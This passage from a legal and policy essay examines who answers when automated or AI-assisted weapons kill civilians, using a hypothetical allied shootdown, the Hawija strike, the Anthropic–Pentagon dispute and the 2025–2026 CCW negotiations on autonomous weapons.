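Command responsibility looks more promising, because it reaches commanders who failed to find out what was going on. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if three things are true:

1. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to.
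2. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.
3. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The "should have known" standard is close to negligence, and it might fit the captain, who never asked how reliable the labels were. But all three conditions require a crime. A doctrine statement cannot commit one, because it has no intent or knowledge, and nobody under the captain's command has committed one either. Lawyers have suggested treating the machine as if it were a subordinate, but the law would still have to invent a crime for it to have committed.

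The captain also has no control beyond the ship, and can't discipline a rule-writer in another navy or even find out who wrote the rules.

Article 28 applies as usual when a person misuses a preset procedure. If a junior officer loads a rule that fires on every aircraft in a busy civil corridor, intending to kill the passengers, the officer commits a war crime. A captain who should have noticed may then answer for it too.

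Soldiers often use "command responsibility" more loosely than the law does. An article on The Cove applies the term to an imagined Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by a partner's AI system. It cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, but those concern a commander's failure to prevent breaches by others. The commander in the article approves the strike personally and would answer for their own act. This distinction favours the survey plane's captain, who approved a rule but did not approve any shot.

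### What the firing state owes

A state can be responsible even if every individual is innocent. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles, which are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible when an action is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The armed forces are part of the state, so the destroyer's shot is the state's act whether a sailor or a program triggered it.

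A state can be responsible without having been at fault, unless the obligation it broke requires fault. The main obligation here is to verify the target, and the destroyer probably breached it by firing on the label alone when it still had five minutes to spare. An inquiry can consider what the navy as a whole could have found out, so it matters less that the captain had only half of the information.

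If the navy really had done everything feasible, there might be no breach and no duty to pay, even though four people died.

A state that commits a breach owes full reparation, mainly to the injured state. The victims' families usually have no direct claim in international law and depend on their government to press one. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the shootdown. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 for each death, without admitting liability.

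### What the sending state owes

The frigate's country did not fire, so its responsibility depends partly on the rule about helping another state commit a wrongful act. Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state that gives such help is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful had it acted itself. The Commission's commentary adds that the state must have intended its help to facilitate the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether this condition belongs in the rule.

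Sharing intelligence can count as aid. Article 16 would not apply to this track, though, with or without the extra condition, because the frigate's country thought it was reporting a hostile aircraft and did not know that the target was a survey plane.

The answer could change after a few accidents. Suppose the sending navy has learned that its ally fires automatically on its labels, and that three of the aircraft fired on were civilian. If it keeps sending bare labels, it does so knowing a great deal about the circumstances. A government might then deliberately avoid asking what its ally does with the tracks. Harriet Moynihan argued in a 2016 paper for the British institute Chatham House that a state that deliberately avoids the truth in this way should not escape responsibility. That seems right, since a state could otherwise avoid responsibility under Article 16 by choosing not to ask.

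Article 16 leaves another gap because it requires the act to be wrongful for both states. If the destroyer's state broke a detailed rule of Additional Protocol I that is not also customary law, and the sending state never joined the Protocol, Article 16 does not apply.

The sending state may have broken its own duties, such as the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war. Germany's Constitutional Court considered a related question in July 2025. Two Yemeni men whose relatives had died in an American drone strike wanted Germany to do more about Ramstein, an American air base on German soil that relays data to the drones. The court accepted that Germany can owe protection to people abroad, but only if there is a sufficient link to Germany and a serious danger of systematic violations of the law. The men lost because the court found that the second condition was not met. A single wrong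 track would not meet that condition, but a guard that regularly removes information about uncertainty might come closer.

### Hawija

The best-documented case of a state attacking on a partner's information involved nothing automatic. On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives blew up and wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood. Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* gives the official estimate of about 70 civilian deaths. Joop's *Yesilgöz' ministerie van Defensie weigert slachtoffers Nederlands bombardement Hawija te compenseren* puts the toll at 85 or more.

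The American-led coalition had supplied most of the intelligence and had predicted no civilian deaths in its damage estimate. A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters held what soldiers called the "red card", the power to refuse a target, but had little independent information for judging one. The officer was in much the same position as the destroyer's captain, who had a veto but no way to check the information. A commission under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager reported in January 2025 that the Netherlands had relied too heavily on its partner and had not looked hard enough for civilians.

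Within weeks, the Dutch defence ministry knew of credible reports that many civilians had died. That June the minister, Jeanine Hennis, told parliament that she knew of no civilian deaths from Dutch strikes. The public learned the truth only in October 2019, from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC.

In January 2026 a later minister, Ruben Brekelmans, went to Iraq and apologised for what he called an error based on inaccurate intelligence. The ministry still maintains that the strike was lawful and that the Netherlands is not liable, according to Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). The apology and the ministry's position are compatible because the duty to verify requires effort rather than a correct result, but they are harder to reconcile with the commission's findings about that effort.

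The Netherlands has paid for rebuilding in Hawija, beginning with more than €4 million, but has paid nothing to individual victims. Its reasons have changed. Brekelmans said that the ministry lacked the information to establish who had suffered what, and that Dutch law did not allow payments to everyone affected. Reporters then found an official compensation office in Kirkuk with files on victims. They also found an Iraqi organisation that had data on more than 300 of them and, according to Joop, had offered it to the Dutch government several times without getting a reply. The ministry had paid relatives after earlier strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq without admitting guilt.

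Brekelmans's successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told parliament in June 2026 that practical difficulty had never been the main argument. Metro reports that she was also worried about setting a precedent and making arbitrary payments. Fear of precedent is at least a consistent reason, but it implies that the government expects more cases like this.

The United States does not appear to have paid anything. If the Dutch strike was lawful, the victims could not rely on Article 16 against the United States, because there was no wrongful act for it to aid.

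### Is there a responsibility gap?

Philosophers had started to worry about this before armed forces used much machine learning. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. At some point neither the maker nor the user can predict it, so it would be unfair to blame either of them, a problem he called a responsibility gap.

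In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons by asking who could be held responsible for what they do. He argued that the programmers may not be to blame if they warned buyers that the weapon could make surprising choices. The commander did not make those choices, and the machine that did cannot be punished in any way that matters to it. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible. He thought a war can be fought justly only if somebody can answer for each death, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

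The survey plane is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. People wrote the threshold, the guard's rules and the doctrine statement in plain terms, and anyone who had read all three could have predicted the shot. Responsibility is hard to place here because many people each contributed a little, a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Requiring someone to read all three would be a simpler solution than a ban. Matthias's argument would apply much better if the label had come from a learned model that engineers had retrained that morning.

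Even then, people can reply that whoever deploys an unpredictable machine has accepted the risk. Civil law already works roughly like this. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that a harm counts as foreseeable if its general kind was, even if nobody could have guessed how it would come about. On this view, an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and doesn't excuse whoever deployed it. They cite, among other cases, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because anyone could have expected burns from a paraffin lamp, even though nobody had expected an explosion.

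This reply is convincing about compensation, but it does not close the gap in criminal law, where somebody who accepted a risk is at most reckless.

In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a person of sufficiently high rank could publicly agree, before an autonomous weapon is used, to take the blame for whatever it does. Punishing people for events they could not control may seem unfair, even if they volunteered. But the proposal would be useful even if nobody were punished, because if no general or minister is willing to accept the blame, the weapon probably isn't ready.

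### War torts

Another way to fill the gap is to set a rule for who pays, regardless of who was at fault. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed this in 2016 under the name "war torts", after tort law, the part of civil law that deals with compensation for injuries. A state that used an autonomous weapon would be strictly liable for any resulting serious violations of the law of war, so victims would not have to prove intent or carelessness. In 2022 she widened the idea to cover all civilian harm in armed conflict, whether or not it was lawful or involved autonomous weapons, so it would include the harm at Hawija.

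A 1972 treaty on damage from space objects provides a precedent. Under the treaty, a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable if the satellite falls and causes damage on the ground. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. When two states launch together, each is liable for the whole amount, and they can settle the shares between themselves afterwards.

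A similar arrangement would suit the frigate and the destroyer. Suppose that an accident like the one involving the survey plane happens once a year and costs $1 million in compensation, and that the sending navy could prevent it by spending $300,000 a year on releasing a simple confidence grade with each label. If only the firing state pays compensation, the sending navy saves nothing by doing this, but if the two split it equally, the sending navy would save $500,000 a year, more than it spends.

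Governments have shown little interest in strict liability. It would expose the states that fight most often to many claims, and those states would have to agree to it. A rich state might also treat compensation as an ordinary running cost. Nor would the scheme resolve Sparrow's original worry, since a state can pay compensation without anyone being blamed. Compensation would still have mattered to the families in Hawija, who have received an apology but no money.

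### The person nearest the button

Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the blamed operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

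In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had reportedly been watching a programme on her phone, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but the company had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never needs intervention, and had switched off the car's own emergency braking.

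On the destroyer, the blame would fall on the operator. The ship's recordings would show that the operator was watching, could have broken off the engagement, and did nothing. The threshold and the guard's rules would be in files in another country. An inquiry that had only the destroyer's records could easily conclude that the cause was human error.

Armed forces have not always behaved as Elish would predict. American investigators cleared the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 of negligence. That was probably fair to the soldiers, but it did not lead to anyone answering for the procedures they had followed or for the criteria that had misclassified the jet. An inquiry can therefore fail by blaming the operator for the system's faults, or by excusing the operator because of those faults without establishing who was responsible for them.

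### What the companies answer for

Manufacturers have the best information about how their products fail but face very little legal risk in war. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that this law does not require companies to make products that comply with it. The duty stays with the armed forces that use the products, which must deal with foreseeable weaknesses, such as poor performance outside the conditions a system was trained for. American courts have also protected manufacturers. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that had built the Aegis system, and a federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992.

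A company can still try to control what customers do with its product, as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude too unreliable. Defense Secretary Hegseth replied that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department.

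At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work.

Both sides had reasonable concerns. Commanders need to know their software will not refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But Anthropic knew more about how its model fails than the people who wanted to rely on it.

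The limits were also weaker than one would expect from the argument about them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have learned from news reports if an officer had connected Claude to a weapon in breach of the contract.

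Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from anyone it likes. The law in her case covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, the law in that case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions".

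Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in mid-November. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government has opposed the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings three times since 2018.

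Neither court decided who would answer if Claude classified a survey plane as hostile, but the dispute bears on that question. If the Pentagon may put a model to any lawful use, it alone chooses the use, and its officials will find it hard to blame the supplier later. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sent the Pentagon a written explanation of his proposed limits, which he said came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. An official who has read such a warning can't easily claim afterwards that a failure was unforeseeable.

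Companies will write fewer of these warnings if they expect to lose business over them. Anthropic argues more broadly in its request for a rehearing that companies risk being punished for refusing Pentagon demands, as summarised by Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government could answer that it excluded Anthropic for keeping the restrictions, and that a supplier who only warned would have nothing to fear. The appeals court's reasoning supports that answer, but Lin's findings about retaliation do not.

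### Records that show who decided what

The answers to most of these questions depend on what somebody knew at a particular time, and memories of that are unreliable, as the crew of the Vincennes showed. For the survey plane, investigators would want at least the following.

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the F-35's software and signal library | Whether a recent change or an outdated entry produced the match |
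| Threshold in force, with the name of whoever set it and the error rate they saw | Whether somebody knowingly accepted one wrong label in eight |
| Guard's rule set, and each message before and after it passed | Who decided to delete the 87% |
| Doctrine statements active on the destroyer, with the captain's approval | Whether the captain had asked how reliable the labels were |
| Times at which corrections left one ship and reached the other | Whether anyone could still have stopped the shot |

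The Cove suggests procedures that would create such records during the work. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud before approving a strike. If the data came from a partner or the model had recently changed, staff would attach a flag. The flag would require more documentation and could trigger a review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike. These habits are sensible for strikes that a person approves, but an automatic shot leaves no time for reading aloud, so the captain would have to go through the same list when loading the doctrine statement.

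Blycha and colleagues note that current software protocols can show that an AI agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the authority had the right to do so. Similarly, the guard's log would show that rule 3 worked as set and deleted the confidence figure, but somebody also needs to record who approved the rule and why.

Records in two countries also have to match. The destroyer's files would contain only a "hostile" label, and the frigate's country would not want to hand over its sensor data to explain that label. The guard could attach a random reference number to every track it releases and keep the original message under the same number. A joint inquiry could then ask for one message without seeing the rest. The two ships' clocks would need to agree to within about a second so that the inquiry could tell whether a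 correction arrived before or after the shot.

States lose records, sometimes to their own advantage. In March 2025, two months after the Sorgdrager commission had reported, the Dutch defence ministry found video of the damage in Hawija that it had believed no longer existed. Poor records can also lead a state to lose in court. In 2022 a court in The Hague, at first instance, held the Netherlands liable for bombing a family's compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why its forces had taken the building for a military target. If more judges took that approach, armed forces would have a self-interested reason to keep good logs.

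The name on an approval can also go out of date, because officers often change posts every two or three years. The person who approved a threshold may have left long before a weapon using it kills anyone, and their successor may never have looked at it. An approval could expire when its signatory leaves, and the system could be designed not to use the threshold until the new officer has read it and signed.

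## Whether existing law is enough or a treaty is needed

A navy can decide by itself to let approvals expire and keep better records, but it can't make an ally do the same. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They disagree about whether to put such rules in a treaty or rely on the existing law of war, and so far they have agreed only on texts that create no new obligations.

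### The principles of 2019

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles. The first is that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including any lethal autonomous ones. The second is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. The others include a responsible chain of human command, legal reviews of new weapons, and protection against hacking and theft. Another is that policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were a person.

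Governments on every side could accept the principle on responsibility because it leaves the main dispute open. Under it, the destroyer's captain remains responsible for shooting down the survey plane, and a commander who sends a munition over a town for an hour remains responsible for what it does. The dispute is over how much either of them must know before switching the weapon on, and whether they must be able to stop it.

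### What the experts wrote

The GGE on LAWS tried to be more specific. It spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, working from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, according to the UN's transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 has five parts, several of which changed before the group adopted its report in September 2026.

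The first part defines the weapons as combinations of arms and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition includes systems that can be used only to damage objects, so it probably covers the frigate's anti-missile gun. The second part confirms that existing law applies and that it puts duties on states and people rather than machines.

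The third part prohibits states from aiming autonomous weapons at civilians, or using any that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. Existing law already forbids all of this. The third part also prohibits using the weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. This rule refers back to existing law too, but it at least gives a commander a question to answer before launch, one that would be hard to answer for the munition over the town.

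The same part requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to provide it, but sets no numerical limits. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters, for example by learning during the mission. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself.

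The fourth part covers legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and steps against automation bias. The fifth requires states to investigate incidents and hold individuals accountable.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and the UN's transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) describe some of the changes that followed.

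| Subject | December 2025 | By early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | Paragraph deleted |
| Permitted targets | Only "military objects" | Restriction removed |
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Knowledge of what the weapon does | States ensure that users understand it | States ensure that users can understand it |
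| Changes that matter | "Significant" ones | "Material" ones |

In den Bosch said he removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia still wanted some text on transfers.

The ICRC welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted to add two limits of its own. Autonomous weapons could be used only against targets that are military by nature, and they could not be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people. The second limit closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty.

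### Control, judgement and their order

Delegations argued for days about the change in word order. In an earlier UN transcript from the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that people could easily read "human judgment and control" as continuous control over the weapon. It said people could also exercise judgement when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission or switch the system on. This is very close to Horowitz's view, and all of these steps come before the weapon has found a target.

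Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. This objection applies to a frigate's air defences but not to a munition that circles for an hour, because people would have time to intervene.

Even the ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but it held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. It therefore regarded all the listed measures as required, although their details would vary. Canada did not think the measures were existing obligations or that states had to apply all of them. Bangladesh worried that phrases like "can limit" would make safeguards optional. If Canada is right, a commander could limit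 the munition to one district, set no limit on duration, and argue that the context allowed it.

The group adopted its report by consensus, but its members interpreted it differently. According to the United Nations, Türkiye recorded its view that references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. Austria told the preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to base a treaty on what was left of the report.

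### The conference in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Khaama Press reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a proposal, and this one failed. The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker mandate.

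The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" ("elaborate" in other reports). Its president, Julien Thöni, said that members would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Governments that oppose a treaty can therefore take part for two years without committing themselves to one. Supporters gain a mandate to produce an instrument, whereas the previous mandate was only for "a set of elements".

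Reports differ on who was responsible for the weak agreement at the UN talks. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and says Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Deutschlandfunk's *UNO-Gespräche über autonome Waffen enden ohne verbindliche Zusage* (2026) names the same three countries but attributes the weak agreement to Russia's resistance. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of acting in bad faith and said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

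Antena 3's account is unclear about Europe's position. It lists European and NATO states as supporting or being open to a new protocol, but later lists Britain, France and Germany as opposing a binding law. These three may have preferred a non-binding text but been willing to accept a protocol if everyone else did. The reports agree that Russia and the United States both resisted a binding commitment. The evidence that Russia did most to obstruct the meeting is fairly good, though it comes largely from unnamed diplomats.

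### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so one state can't block its resolutions. Its First Committee handles disarmament. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* report the first two votes below, and the latter also reports the nuclear vote.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
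|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | Concern about autonomous weapons, and a request for a report | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| Assembly, December 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that include AI | 118 | 9 | 44 |

Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 text, while China, Israel and Türkiye were among those that abstained. In December 2024 the full Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations in New York on autonomous weapons. Anews reports that after the conference in Geneva, the ICRC cited a First Committee resolution of autumn 2026 in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC did not say in its statement how many states had opposed the resolution or abstained.

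Support for a treaty is smaller than these majorities, because a state can vote for a report or for "an instrument" without accepting any particular limit on its weapons. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members. By November, about 100 states wanted binding rules soon.

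A government can vote against a resolution even if it agrees with part of it. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all opposed the resolution on nuclear command, although the American government had committed in 2022 to keeping a human in the loop for nuclear use. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which these governments may have disliked more than the part about human control.

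### What a treaty would add

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It said states should choose their own forms of human control. Supporters of this view can add that a treaty may bind mainly the countries that build few such weapons. If the frigate's country accepts a strict limit and its enemy doesn't, the frigate may lose a useful defence while the enemy loses nothing.

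Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but they object that governments draw different conclusions from it, for example about how certain an attacker must be of a target. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches". These differences are especially awkward for allies, because the frigate's officers may release a label under one standard of certainty and the destroyer's captain may fire on the basis of that label under another.

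Common wording would help here only if it were more precise than the law it replaced. A treaty that only told states to use weapons lawfully and keep "context-appropriate" control would change nothing for either navy. A treaty is therefore most justified if it adds rules that existing law lacks, such as a ban on weapons that target people or a maximum duration for a search.

### Mines and lasers

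CCW members have adopted rules of this kind before. Indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful in the early 1990s, but landmines still killed and injured thousands of civilians every year. In 1996 the members tightened the convention's protocol on mines. The amended protocol requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

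The United States, Russia, China and India all accepted these limits on how long mines stay live. The limits are presets because engineers build the timing into the mine before anyone lays it. Testers can check the timing by setting out mines and counting how many remain live. So major military powers will sometimes agree to numerical limits on a weapon that fires by itself, at least when the limits let them keep using it.

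Many governments thought the protocol too weak and negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW. More than 160 states joined the ban, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The four powers that had accepted the weaker rules stayed out, though the ban may still have influenced some of them. American forces have hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But Russia has laid large numbers in Ukraine, and five European countries have since left the treaty because they feared Russia, which never joined.

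The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the better precedent for acting early. American military lawyers concluded in 1988 that using a laser to blind enemy soldiers would be lawful, while others thought it would cause unnecessary suffering. The protocol settled the question before such weapons were in wide use, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. It seems to have worked well, since there are no well-documented cases of armies blinding soldiers with lasers on a large scale.

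However, armies lost little by giving up these lasers. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept their rangefinders and target markers, even though some can damage eyes. The GGE's definition is based on what a weapon can do, so it is harder to evade, but it also covers equipment that navies already rely on, such as the frigate's gun. Few governments would ban everything it covers.

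The two precedents therefore suggest different rules for different weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would resemble the laser protocol if armies decide they can do without such weapons, and the 1997 mine ban otherwise. Limits on how long and over what area other autonomous weapons can operate would be more like the 1996 rules on mines.

Antena 3 notes that the CCW has adopted no new law to regulate weapons in 30 years (its 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions), and that states banned cluster munitions outside the CCW in 2008. Infocom reports that some observers and former officers now think states should be ready to negotiate outside it again. Doing so would probably produce a stronger text but include fewer of the countries that make autonomous weapons.

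### Inspecting a setting

Under existing law or a new treaty, someone has to check whether states obey the rules. Inspectors can watch soldiers destroy a stockpile of mines, but autonomy is harder to verify because it depends on a weapon's software and on how people use it. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the United States acknowledged that under its own policy the same tank-recognising missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how an operator uses it.

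The GGE's definition removes part of this difficulty, because it covers any missile that is able to search, however its crew uses it. But a software update can change what a weapon is able to do. For example, the owner of a drone that attacks only vehicles its pilot has marked could install a version that searches for tanks by itself, then reinstall the old one a day later, before an inspection. The drone would have met the definition for that day without any change to its hardware. A limit on duration is even easier to alter, because someone only has to change 60 minutes to 600.

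If 100 of a state's 10,000 drones carry a forbidden software version, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the owner can update every drone overnight, the inspectors learn only what was installed that day, and inspecting more drones does not solve this.

Inspectors could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare fingerprints later without reading the software. But they could not tell from the fingerprint what the software does, and they would need a way to confirm that the drone is running that file. Frequent updates would also require new fingerprints. States might not cooperate either. Türkiye recorded in September that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data.

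Some limits are easier to inspect because they depend on hardware. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes can't search for an hour, whatever its settings. To check other limits, investigators would have to rely mostly on records after an incident. A treaty could require states to keep those records in a form that nobody can change undetected.

The lack of inspections need not rule out a treaty. The protocol on blinding lasers has none, and the mine ban relies mainly on members' own reports. States also do not inspect one another's decisions on proportionality. But an army under heavy jamming would gain far more from secretly letting its drones search for targets on their own than from blinding soldiers with lasers, so states would be much more tempted to break a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would be useful for judging a well-documented strike, but governments could not safely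 rely on it to stop an enemy from preparing a forbidden mode in secret.

### Labels that cross a border

The GGE's December text has no clause on passing data from one platform or state to another. It probably covers the destroyer in automatic mode, because the destroyer's system can identify, select and engage targets by itself. The destroyer's navy would have to test the system, train the crew and anticipate the system's effects. A lawyer might argue that the F-35, the guard and the destroyer together form a "functionally integrated combination", so all three are covered. That reading seems too broad, since two countries own the parts and the frigate's country may not know that the destroyer fires automatically on its labels.

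Even if the argument succeeded, none of the clauses would specifically require the frigate's country to send the 87% figure or deliver corrections quickly. The clause on investigations calls for "effective internal mechanisms" in each state, which would leave half the evidence in each country.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that set up informal talks in Geneva on more than weapons. The talks could cover the F-35's identification software, or the software that recommended the school in Minab as a target. They might still not cover the information-release guard, because it applies a fixed table of rules and contains no AI.

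The two navies could add confidence grades and faster corrections to their own exchange agreement, and tell each other which labels can trigger automatic fire. They could do this without waiting for 128 states to act.
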